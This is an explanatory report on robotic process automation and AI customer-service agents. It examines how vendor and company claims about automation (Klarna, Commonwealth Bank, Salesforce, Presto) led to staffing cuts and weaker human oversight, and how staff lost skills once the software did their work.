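*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim et al., 2026) documents a silent failure in a robot that downloaded breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website for a doctor in Brazil. Some pages contained several frames (pages within the page), and the robot picked the largest, which did not always hold the report. At other times it tried to read a frame that was still loading. Over two rounds, 5 of its 147 downloads were wrong. The team first suspected the size of the browser window and found the real cause only by studying the robot's logs. They could count the errors because they had a list of the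 correct reports, which an ordinary office would not have.

Exception handlers work through the queue. They track down missing orders, phone suppliers, enter awkward invoices by hand and tell the developer when a problem keeps returning. If the robot has been making wrong entries, they also have to work out when the errors began and reverse the entries. The queue does not help with this because it contains only the problems the robot's rules can detect. A low exception rate may mean that the robot rarely fails, or that its rules miss most of its failures.

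The exception rate also understates how much work remains. If a clerk needs six minutes per invoice, the company in the example needed 1,000 hours of work a month before it had a robot. Suppose the robot completes 90% of the invoices, and the harder 10% take 20 minutes each. People still have 333 hours of work, a third of the original amount. A manager who cut staff by 90% would have enough people for only 100 of those hours. If a changed screen then stopped the robot for a day, staff would also have to type in 450 ordinary invoices, which would take 45 hours.

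### Digital workers and audited hours

Vendors often call their robots "digital workers", which encourages buyers to count them as staff. UiPath, a leading RPA vendor, described its vision as "one robot for every person" in a letter to the US Federal Reserve. The investment bank Cowen described UiPath's products as a way "to fully automate enterprises". EY, a consulting firm that installs robots for clients, promised a "virtual workforce" in *Get ready for robots* (2016) and said a robot in Europe costs 10% to 20% as much as an employee.

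The same companies give more cautious advice elsewhere. EY recommended automating about 70% of a process at first and leaving the most valuable 30% to people. UiPath's *Why RPA deployments fail* warns that many companies underestimate the work that follows installation and expect robots to keep running without support. A careful buyer could learn from this advice that the system needed people, as drivers could from Tesla's warnings.

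Buyers have also reported savings that auditors could not confirm. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development said that 14 robots were saving 13,644 hours of work a year. Its inspector general found only seven robots, which saved 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). At 2,080 paid hours per employee a year, the confirmed savings equal the work of about half an employee, rather than the six or seven implied by the department's figure.

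The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, reported for 2020 that over 70 robots freed more than 240,000 hours a year, equal to about 115 full-time jobs. The GSA Office of Inspector General concluded in November 2023 that the agency had no evidence to support the savings. It told the agency to measure what each robot did and record what each cost to develop. The office's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) confirms that the agency has taken appropriate action on both points. Another of its audits, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program*, recommended a review of whether the agency's controls for monitoring robots worked.

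In both cases the deployer, not a vendor, reported the figure. GSA also said it wanted robots to free employees for work that needs judgement, so its claim of 240,000 hours does not imply that it cut jobs. But an organisation that doesn't measure how much work its robots do cannot know how many people it still needs.

Costs are also easy to miss. TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit of robots at the US tax agency, recommended charging both direct and indirect costs to each project so that managers would know the full cost of a robot. Maintenance is a large part of that cost. In The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, a co-founder of an RPA services firm says that robots need more maintenance than traditional IT systems. McKinsey's *To succeed with bots, humans need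 to play a bigger role* describes teams that rush to deploy robots and neglect maintenance until change requests and technical exceptions threaten to halt all of them. McKinsey's *Burned by the bots* explains that exceptions multiply because what seems like a single task can vary from case to case. For example, retrieving a salary statement may involve a different set of systems if the employee is on maternity leave.

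These sources know the business well, but they also sell advice or maintenance. There is less independent research. Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024), in *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, interviewed people about implementation problems because few earlier studies had examined them. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes another set of interviews, in which professionals said companies often use robots as a "Band-Aid" for faulty systems. Interviews can identify problems but cannot show how many cases robots get wrong, and independent measurements of exception rates across many companies are hard to find.

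No published study appears to link a vendor's claim to a cut in the staff who handle exceptions. The nearest evidence is advice from EY, a seller of automation, that clients should release employees as part of an RPA project. EY warned that otherwise people would "drift off" to improve service or do more interesting work, and the savings would not appear. The advice does not show that any client followed it, or that the people who left were the ones handling exceptions.

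### The 30% to 50% failure figure

Critics of RPA often say that 30% to 50% of projects fail. The figure seems to come from the same EY paper, in which the firm reported having seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY did not give the number of projects, the period or a definition of failure. The problems it discusses include late delivery, savings that never appeared and managers who withdrew their support, all of which can happen even if the robot makes no errors.

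EY also probably saw more failures than a random sample would contain, because companies often called the firm in after a first attempt had failed. It had a commercial interest in the subject too. The paper attributes failures to common management mistakes rather than the technology, and offers EY's help in avoiding them. Its author, Chris Lamberton, also promoted EY's robot projects in an interview on UiPath's website.

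The claim became firmer with repetition, and a consultant's remark came to sound like a research finding that others had confirmed. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) introduces the 30% to 50% rate with "an EY study reveals" and drops the words "as many as". *Automation*, by the technology advisory firm ISG, attributes the rate to "some studies".

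The remark is reasonable evidence that many early projects went wrong, but it does not show how likely a new one is to fail. It also does not cover the failure rate that matters for staffing, which is the share of cases a working robot gets wrong. A project that fails before launch usually leaves the clerks in their jobs, so oversight is more at risk when the automation works.

### An accounting firm that forgot how to do its work

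In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied AccComp, their pseudonym for an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm's automation worked well for seven years. Some of its accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, and calculated how much value these lost each year (depreciation).

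This is difficult because a company can depreciate the same asset differently in its accounts and its tax return. Suppose a €100,000 machine loses €10,000 of its value in the first year according to the accounts, but €25,000 for tax purposes. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and update it every year. If nobody does, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

In 2008 AccComp bought specialised, rule-based accounting software, which the study calls FAMSyst. It didn't operate other programs' screens as a software robot does, but it took over the same kind of work. Accountants entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and FAMSyst did the rest. It kept up with changes in tax law, produced reports that looked like the official tax form and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. It rarely made mistakes, and the tax office's queries, which had been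 frequent, almost stopped.

As precautions, AccComp used FAMSyst's ability to show the logic behind its figures and sent one accountant to outside training, who could then keep the others up to date. But the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One often stopped listening during internal training because the software already dealt with the rules. Another pasted FAMSyst's suggested answers into replies to the tax office without much thought. The accountants had largely stopped checking the reports, although they were still legally responsible for them.

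In 2015 managers replaced FAMSyst and the firm's main accounting system with a single new system, to standardise their software. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on FAMSyst. The new system had no functions designed for fixed assets, so the accountants had to return to spreadsheets. The colleague who had received the outside training disliked the decision and soon left.

Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants had not known that FAMSyst did this for them. AccComp had to bring in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor to trace the differences and correct the tax reports.

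The accountants then relearned the work from old client files, tax law and the FAMSyst manual. Managers made training compulsory and told the accountants to write down what they learned. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based this account on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at AccComp. Only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested their abilities before or after. Two of them had joined the department around when FAMSyst arrived, so they may never have learned the hardest parts of the job. But the missing entries are evidence that the department as a whole could no longer do the work.

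AccComp lost much of its human oversight even though it did not dismiss its accountants and there is no sign that FAMSyst's maker exaggerated what the software could do. The accountants believed, correctly, that the software was reliable.

### How reliance wears away skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a cycle. People give a tedious task to software and get immediate relief. When nothing goes wrong, they begin to assume that nothing will, and they stop following what the software does, keeping up with the rules and examining the results. Without practice, their skill fades and the task becomes harder to do themselves, so they rely on the software even more.

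Managers can strengthen this cycle. At AccComp, automation let the same staff do more work with no visible harm, so managers saw little need to enforce training. They encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, and they never tested the accountants' knowledge. In other professions, such as medicine, outside pressure to maintain standards may keep managers from becoming so relaxed.

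Staff named as a fallback for an automated system may be unable to take over its work. In 2014 AccComp could have named several experienced accountants as its fallback for FAMSyst, but probably only the one with outside training could have done the work promptly. Similarly, if a robot enters every ordinary invoice, a new clerk who handles only the exceptions may never learn to process invoices fast enough to take over when the robot stops.

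The break-even formula omits this loss because it counts only the errors that checks prevent, and checks on FAMSyst would have prevented very few. But doing some cases by hand also keeps staff able to work without the system, which matters a great deal if the system fails or a manager replaces it. A deployer can test this ability in advance by having fallback staff process a few cases each month without the software and comparing the results.

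### Moving staff to other work

Some companies have used robots to change what employees do while keeping the process under control. *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) describes a British outsourcing company whose 27 robots handled about 120,000 transactions a month. Xchanging moved employees to other work instead of laying them off, so people who knew the process remained available. The researchers visited too early in the programme to find out whether those employees would still remember the work after seven years.

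AccComp eventually adopted a similar approach. It resumed automating the repetitive parts of fixed-asset work, but expected each team to understand the task and to ask its leader for help only as a last resort. EY's complaint about people who "drift off" is indirect evidence that companies often keep staff after automating their tasks. EY regarded this as a lost saving, but it may have left companies with some people who could take over if the automation failed, provided they stayed in practice.

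In *What Do You See In Your Bot?*, a case study of the Dutch KAS Bank, Oshri and Plugge caution that the way people and robots work together does not always bring the expected gains in efficiency and service.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

RPA vendors are now adding AI agents, in which a language model chooses each action instead of following a fixed script. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established automation platforms let customers add agents to their workflows, for example to draft email replies or send messages to the right employee. An event or a schedule typically starts these workflows, which then run unattended.

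Agents can cope with some changes that would stop a robot. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared a UiPath robot with an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In one task, the boxes on a web form moved after each round. The agent kept finding the right ones, but the program running it froze before it could finish. In an invoice task, the robot succeeded in all ten runs and the agent in six, though with so few runs, chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.087). The robot took 20 seconds per run and the agent took 203. Setup took about 15 minutes for the agent and four hours for the robot, although the developer spent two of the robot's four hours learning a tool and correcting a mistake.

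Schulz and colleagues also tested an agent on the breast-scan reports, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The table combines two rounds held a week apart with the same patients.

| Measure | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports downloaded, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Seconds per patient | 16 | 207 |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The website's layout did not change between the rounds, so they did not test the agent's main advantage. Much stronger models than those in either experiment were available by the end of 2026 and would probably make fewer errors. Neither experiment examined how many people a deployer keeps, so they provide no evidence that claims about agents have led to cuts in exception staff.

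They do suggest that agents need a different kind of checking. Schulz and colleagues' agent missed five of the 71 reports in the first round and none in the second. If a buyer had used only the second round as an acceptance test (a trial on its own cases before relying on the system), it would have concluded that the agent never missed a report. A robot with fixed rules tends to repeat an error whenever the same conditions return, so a reviewer who finds one wrong entry can look for the others and have a developer correct the rule. An agent's errors may be less regular, so reviewers need to take larger samples and keep taking them.

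An agent may also continue after a screen change that would have stopped a robot. This saves manual work if the agent reads the new screen correctly. If it misreads the screen, it keeps making wrong entries, and no stoppage alerts staff to the change.

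## Customer-service automation and staff cuts, 2024 to 2026

A customer-service AI agent looks for the answer to a customer's question in help pages or account records, then either replies or passes the conversation to an employee, which companies call escalation. The employees who take escalated conversations are the fallback staff, and they don't normally see the conversations that the agent finishes alone. The agent's mistakes reach the customer, rather than a clerk or an accounting system as in a back office, and the customer may be the only person who reads what the agent wrote.

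Companies often measure how well customer-service automation works by its resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent finished without help. The remainder is roughly the human intervention rate, the share in which a person had to step in. Neither rate measures how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent has 100,000 conversations a month and finishes 80,000 of them, but gives a wrong answer in 3% of those. The company reports a resolution rate of 80%, and 2,400 customers leave with wrong information. If engineers then get the agent to escalate those 2,400 conversations, the service improves but the resolution rate falls to 77.6%.

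### Klarna and the work of 700 people

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made an early and much-repeated claim. On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its new assistant, which ran on OpenAI's models, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees. The company also said customers were as satisfied as with human staff, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in less than 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

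Klarna first made this claim as a deployer, but it soon became a vendor's claim too. OpenAI's *Klarna* presents the same figures to potential customers. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in Klarna, wrote in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that every company it talked to now wanted to know how to get "the Klarna customer support thing". Buyers may trust another customer more than a salesperson, but Klarna also had something to gain. According to the trade publication CX Dive, it laid off workers and paused hiring in 2024 as it began preparing to sell shares to the public.

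The figure of 700 depends on how long an employee would have spent on each conversation. At 160 hours a month each, 700 people work 112,000 hours, which allows just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. If employees had spent the full 11 minutes on each one, Klarna would have needed about 2,600 people. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since an employee can handle several chats at once and many chatbot conversations are trivial. The estimate may even be too low. But another company can't apply it to its own call centre without knowing what Klarna assumed.

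The fall in repeat inquiries comes closest to measuring accuracy. If 20 in every 100 inquiries used to be repeats and 15 are now, the assistant is probably solving some problems that employees did not. But the figure doesn't measure how many customers believed a wrong answer. The satisfaction scores could mislead if the assistant received the easier questions, on which employees would also have scored well.

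Direct Selling News reported that customers could still choose a live agent after the launch, but Klarna was shrinking its workforce. Fortune (2024) reported in December 2024 that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had used an AI-generated version of himself to present the company's results, to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. He had also promised employees part of the productivity gains in their pay. This gave employees, who were best placed to notice the system's faults, a reason to want it to succeed.

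In mid-2025 Siemiatkowski said that people would provide a "VIP" service while AI answered the easy questions. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes how Klarna began recruiting agents from its own customers, who could log in when demand rose. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. Klarna kept the assistant, however, and in November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that it was doing the work of more than 853 people and had saved $60 million.

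*Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) reports that Klarna still combined AI with human agents in June 2026. According to Miller, the assistant does the work of about 800 people and handles about 1.3 million inquiries a month. That is roughly 1,600 inquiries for each employee replaced, compared with 3,300 conversations in the 2024 announcement. The assistant may now be taking harder questions, or the two sources may count inquiries differently. In either case, buyers cannot treat "the work of one employee" as a fixed unit when planning staffing.

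Klarna's return to human staff suggests that it had kept too few people for the service it wanted to offer. It does not prove that the claim that the assistant did the work of 700 agents was false, since Klarna was recruiting people while its estimate of the assistant's output was rising. To test that claim, an outsider would need to know how many people Klarna recruited and how long escalated customers waited before and after. There is also no evidence that OpenAI's promises caused the original cuts. Klarna had its own month of results and was preparing for a share sale, and either could have influenced the decision.

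### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, put a voice bot on its customer phone line in June 2025. The bot asks callers what they need and passes them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It can also confirm a caller's identity and give an account balance.

In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles. MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe* repeats an Australian Financial Review report that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The claim again came from the deployer, and none of the accounts of the dispute mentions a vendor's promise.

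The reduction of 2,000 calls a week was small relative to the bank's total. According to a later article by Microsoft, which built a new customer-service platform with CBA, the contact centre receives 50,000 phone calls a day, so the reduction was 0.8% of calls over a five-day week. At Australia's standard 38 hours a week, the 45 jobs amount to 1,710 hours of work. The 2,000 calls would have filled those hours only if each had lasted about 51 minutes. If each had lasted ten minutes, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people.

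The bank may have had a better argument than the one it publicised. A bot that checks identities also shortens the calls that employees still answer. Saving 25 seconds on each of 250,000 weekly calls would free 45 people, but only if the number of calls stayed the same.

Staff in the Finance Sector Union reported that calls were instead increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The bank was also advertising about 220 frontline vacancies in its retail division. The union accused it of hiding the call figures and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

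On 21 August 2025 the bank reversed the decision. It said in a statement that the assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank apologised and let the 45 employees stay, move to another job or leave with a payment. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, managers admitted that they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue over several months.

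Both sides' figures could be correct. The bot may have removed 2,000 calls a week while other causes added more than that, so the line would have been even busier without it. The bank's mistake was to plan staffing around the calls the bot removed without allowing for how many would still come in. Employees could see this mistake because they answered the phones and the queue was growing. If the bot had been giving callers wrong balances, employees would have found that much harder to detect.

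The Finance Sector Union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, offered a rival explanation, accusing the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs", as Information Age reported. According to the union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, the bank was cutting 90 jobs in all, including online messaging roles whose work it was also doing in India. If Angrisano is right, the claim about calls made the decision easier to defend but did not cause it. The bank's quick reversal fits this explanation and an honest forecasting error equally well.

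CBA has since automated much more. Tarre (2026) reports in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* that the new platform handles over two million conversations a month by voice and message. According to Microsoft, the system answers simple questions itself, follows fixed steps for regulated matters such as a fraud dispute, and hands sensitive conversations to an employee with their full context. In May 2026, about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions were resolved without leaving the messaging channel.

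The bank has also kept cutting jobs. The union counted more than 1,000 cuts by September 2026, many of them in technology, though the bank said over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles (Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026)). In an interview reproduced in *CBA cuts 300 jobs as it prepares workers for an AI-driven 'shift'*, its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said one lesson of the previous year was to speak to employees earlier, before technology affected their roles. Earlier conversations would make job cuts less of a shock, but they would not improve the bank's forecasts of call volumes.

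### Salesforce as its own customer

Salesforce, an American company that sells software for managing customer relations, is both a vendor and a deployer of AI agents. It sells them under the name Agentforce and has used them since early 2025 to answer questions on its own help site. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, calls the company "customer zero" for the product, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

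In a podcast interview that drew wide attention in September 2025, Benioff said he had reduced the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Agentforce and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. In a gentler statement, reported in TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*, the company said support cases had declined, so it no longer needed to actively fill vacancies for support engineers. Salesforce also says, under the heading "Reshaping, Not Reducing", that it has retrained and redeployed people. The 4,000 figure is therefore the fall in support posts, not the number of people who lost their jobs.

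Benioff's figures make the cut look proportionate. If people had previously handled all 3 million conversations, each of the 9,000 would have handled about 333. The remaining 5,000 people have 1.5 million to handle, or 300 each, so customers who needed a person would have been slightly better served than before.

This assumes that every Agentforce conversation replaced one with an employee, which later figures make doubtful. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Agentforce had handled 3 million conversations in just over a year, while support cases had fallen by 8%, or more than 170,000. Salesforce puts the agent's resolution rate at 63%, which would mean about 1.9 million resolved conversations, or roughly eleven for each case by which the total fell. Many of the people who used the agent would presumably have searched the help pages before, without contacting an employee.

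Customer growth accounts for part of the gap, because cases would have risen without the agent. If they would have risen by 10%, the agent prevented about 380,000 cases, still only one for every five conversations it resolved. Support positions fell by 44%. Employees may now work much faster with AI tools, the agent may close many of the remaining cases itself, or Salesforce may have had more support staff than it needed. It is not possible to tell from the published figures which of these explanations is right. A buyer who copied the 44% cut because of the 63% figure would be relying on a measure of how often people get an answer from software, not how much work the software takes away from staff.

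Salesforce's removal of 4,000 of its own support posts is also a claim about what its AI agent can do. It is more persuasive than a brochure because the company risks losing its own customers if the agent fails. But Salesforce's position is unusual. The questions on its help site are about its own products, it wrote the documentation for them, and its own engineers can repair the agent. Salesforce also sells the agent, so the cuts advertise its product.

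The agent is supposed to escalate questions that need judgement, are complex or are extremely urgent. At a 63% resolution rate, up to 37% of conversations may need a person, although some of those customers probably give up. In April 2026, Salesforce was still forecasting further falls in its caseload.

### How often companies cut before they measure

Surveys of executives can suggest whether these three companies are typical. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports on a survey that asked executives about cuts companies had made "in anticipation of AI". According to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, 39% of the 1,006 executives reported low to moderate reductions and 21% reported large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people for the same reason.

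This survey is the most direct evidence that employers often cut staff before they have measured what a system can do. Its sample is broad, covering senior executives from 11 countries and 32 industries. But the wording does not distinguish executives who believed a vendor from those who made an independent forecast, or from those who wanted to cut jobs anyway and found AI an acceptable reason. "Large" may mean 5% to one person and 30% to another. The survey does not identify which jobs were cut, so it cannot show how many involved checking or backing up an AI system.

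Return on AI Institute's *Study* reports that organisations which measure AI's value and train their staff outperform others. It also describes the institute as a research partner of Scaled Agile, a company that sells management training, so the institute has a commercial interest in this finding. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that the institute tells leaders not to base staffing decisions on unproven potential, which is still sensible advice.

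Gartner's survey of 350 large companies suggests that the typical workforce cut is modest. In the survey, 80% of companies reported reductions, regardless of their returns. CIO (2026), which dates the survey to late 2025, gives the average reduction as between 1% and 15%. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst behind the survey, told Angelo that the cuts looked like a one-time exercise "by many in small amounts". Salesforce's 44% reduction in support posts is therefore a poor guide to what most companies have done. Every company surveyed was using or piloting automation, so the survey cannot show how many would have cut jobs without it.

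There is less evidence on how many companies later change their minds. ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI* (2026) cites a survey in which a third of British technology leaders said they had cut staff in favour of AI and regretted it. It also cites Forrester's suggestion that companies trying to regain lost talent may hire offshore. Information Age reports that IBM rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division with AI. Regret is weaker evidence than rehiring. A company that rehires elsewhere at lower pay may still have saved money, even if its first decision was a mistake.

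### Withdrawn agents

Sinch, which sells communications technology to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% said their organisation had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent after deploying it. The most common reason was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company could not work out what had gone wrong.

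The 74% is the share of companies that had withdrawn at least one agent, and it is little guide to how often agents fail. If each agent had a one-in-five chance of being withdrawn, a company that had tried six would have about a 74% chance of having withdrawn at least one. Sinch also found that 62% of companies had agents in operation, so at least 36% had agents running despite having withdrawn one before. Oversight depends more on whether companies that withdrew an agent still had enough people to take over its work, which the survey did not establish.

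Among companies with the most mature rules for governing AI, the share was 81%. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, attributes this to better monitoring, which finds failures sooner. That is plausible, and would mean that some companies with few withdrawals are missing their failures. The same pattern would also appear if companies with mature rules ran more agents. Sinch also found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which it sells, predicted success better than a company's spending or the maturity of its rules.

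### Releasing agents without human review

A company can reduce oversight earlier, when engineers decide whether a new version of an agent is ready for customers. They usually run it through an automated evaluation, a set of test cases that software scores. An employee may then look at the results, or the version may go live as soon as it passes.

*The agent evaluation gap* (2026), by the technology publication VentureBeat, reports a June 2026 survey of 157 companies. Half had released an agent or another language-model feature in the past year that passed their own tests and then failed a customer, and a quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation. Even so, 34% already allowed some low-risk agents to go live without human review, and another 33% were working to allow it within twelve months. About a quarter checked the quality of live conversations as they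 happened.

These answers concern the release of new versions. A company can let software approve an update and still have plenty of employees to take escalated calls, so the 34% is not the share of companies with unsupervised agents. Respondents also chose to take part, and VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* calls the results directional. All the companies had at least 100 employees.

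VentureBeat repeated the questions in July. *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of companies that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled in a month, while the share that had suffered a failure stayed just under half. The growth in trust came mainly from companies that had not yet had such a failure. But 5% of 157 companies is only about eight, so the increase may be only about fifteen companies, and the two surveys may have had different respondents.

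The more surprising July result is that companies whose tests had let a failure through were the most likely to remove people from the process. The companies furthest ahead with automation may have more agents, and so more chances for one to fail, and may also be closer to removing human review. The survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the failures came first. Still, the result is hard to explain by inflated claims alone, because these companies were removing human review even though they had seen a system pass its tests and then fail.

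### Staff numbers and oversight

The strongest objection to using these cases as evidence about oversight is that most call-centre employees answer customers rather than oversee anything. If software takes over the simple questions, a company can dismiss half its staff without making anyone wait longer for help. It could also improve oversight by asking a few of the remaining employees to read the software's conversations with customers.

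Customer-service staff become part of the oversight when an AI agent escalates conversations to them, so the relevant number is how many staff are available per escalated conversation. How long those customers wait, and how many of the agent's finished conversations an employee reads, would also be more informative than headcount. The headline figures from Klarna, CBA and Salesforce measure none of these. Of the three companies, CBA provides the best evidence of a staff shortage, because it had team leaders answering phones.

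Cuts outside customer service may affect oversight more. In October 2026 National Australia Bank (NAB) announced 1,500 job cuts, including some in risk and compliance, where staff check for errors and rule breaches. Ed Husic, who chairs the Australian parliament's banking committee, called this "frankly disturbing", according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). NAB then delayed the layoffs until late January. Husic's committee called the heads of Australia's four largest banks to hearings on 12 and 13 November, where it expected to ask about AI and offshoring. Because the banks use both, it is difficult to tell how much of any cut depended on beliefs about what AI could do.

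A board can also set a savings target before any vendor makes a claim. Leggett told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times (2026), that she increasingly saw boards order managers to automate "vast swathes of customer service jobs", because the boards regard the department as a cost. A manager with such an order needs a vendor who claims that much automation is possible. An honest vendor who advised keeping more staff might lose the sale to one who did not, and the cut would still go ahead.

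### Whether better models have made the claims true

Language models have improved greatly since Klarna launched its assistant, so a claim that overstated their abilities in early 2024 may be accurate now, or may even understate them. The three companies' later figures are consistent with this, but they measure different things.

| Company and date | Published result | What a buyer would still need to know |
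|---|---|---|
| Klarna, February 2024 | 25% fewer repeat inquiries | How many customers accepted a wrong answer |
| Salesforce, 2025 | 63% of customer questions resolved | How many would otherwise have reached an employee |
| Salesforce, April 2026 | 8% fewer support cases | How much work each remaining case takes |
| CBA, May 2026 | 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions resolved in that channel | How many of the resolutions were correct |

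CBA's 84.6% is higher than Salesforce's 63%, but this doesn't show that agents improved in between. A bank's customers may mostly ask simple questions about balances and cards, while people who contact Salesforce may be trying to fix complicated software. To measure progress, a company would have to give its old and new agents the same questions and have people mark the answers.

Companies also tend to give a better agent harder work. An assistant that only explained the refund policy in 2024 may issue refunds in 2026, so it can make fewer mistakes per conversation while each mistake does more harm. Gartner's *The AI Agent Reality Check* (2026) advised in July that agents are currently valuable where errors have little impact on the business.

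Suppose again that a check costs $4 and reviewers catch 80% of failures. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs $10, the break-even failure rate is 50%, and review saves money only when the agent fails more often than that. If a mishandled fraud dispute costs $2,000, the break-even rate is 0.25%. If a new model then reduces the failure rate from 5% to 1%, the company should still leave the opening hours unchecked and still review the fraud disputes. The improvement changes the right decision only for questions on which a mistake costs between $100 and $500.

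A deployer therefore needs a separate failure rate for each kind of question, which it can't get from a resolution rate. Its employees can estimate these rates by reading a random sample of the conversations that the agent finished alone. In 500 such conversations about refunds, they would find about 25 wrong answers if the agent failed 5% of the time, and about 5 if it failed 1%.

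## Presto, Evolv and Pieces: enforcement against claims about accuracy and staffing

A deployer that checks samples of its system's finished work can learn how often the work is right, but not whether software or a person did it. Restaurants that installed an AI order-taker called Presto Voice in their drive-through lanes were often getting orders typed by people in the Philippines and India. Its maker, Presto Automation, is one of three American vendors that settled with US authorities in 2024 and early 2025 over claims about accuracy or staffing. The others are Evolv, which sells weapons scanners to schools, and Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. None of the three admitted wrongdoing, and none of the cases went to trial.

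### Presto's workers abroad

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the version of Presto Voice introduced in September 2022 could not process any order without human help (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). The software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker abroad read the text and entered the order, and the software spoke a confirmation to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, could finish some orders alone, but workers still had to enter about 70% of all orders.

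Presto told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that its product eliminated "human order taking". It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If a worker abroad typed in the whole order, Presto still counted it as one without intervention.

Presto's executives knew the terms could mislead. In October 2022 one of them advised against quoting an automation rate to customers because "it infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023 another complained that Presto was telling investors about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". The 95% figure was also too high by Presto's own definition. In December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, the company disclosed that restaurants using its technology averaged 85% and only some reached 95%.

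Until September 2022, every Presto unit in use ran on software from a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto reported Hi Auto's completion rates of 95% to 99% without verifying them or telling investors where they came from.

### How hidden workers change a reliability figure

Suppose a restaurant with the pilot version takes 1,000 drive-through orders a day, and its staff step in on 150 of them, in line with Presto's 85% average. The manager sees a human intervention rate of 15%, but the vendor's workers enter about 700 of the orders, so the true rate is at least 70%.

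The manager could run an acceptance test and still not notice that the vendor's workers were helping the software, because the orders would come out right. The test would measure the software and the workers together, so its result would hold only as long as the vendor kept paying the workers. Cutting the restaurant's order-taking staff would then be a reasonable decision about the service as it stood, but the manager would be wrong to assume that the service could not change.

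If the vendor withdrew its workers without changing the software, restaurant staff would have to handle at least 700 orders a day instead of 150. The original version would stop working. Software that failed to detect its own mistakes would cause a less obvious problem, because wrong orders would go straight to the kitchen.

Vendors pay for the workers who assist their software, so they have a reason to withdraw them. Presto later offered a version called Pure AI that runs without such workers. According to Verdict Foodservice, the software attempts each order alone and passes it to a restaurant employee when it detects that it cannot finish. This division of labour is honest, and the software may have improved enough to need little help, but the restaurant's employees now do the human work that remains.

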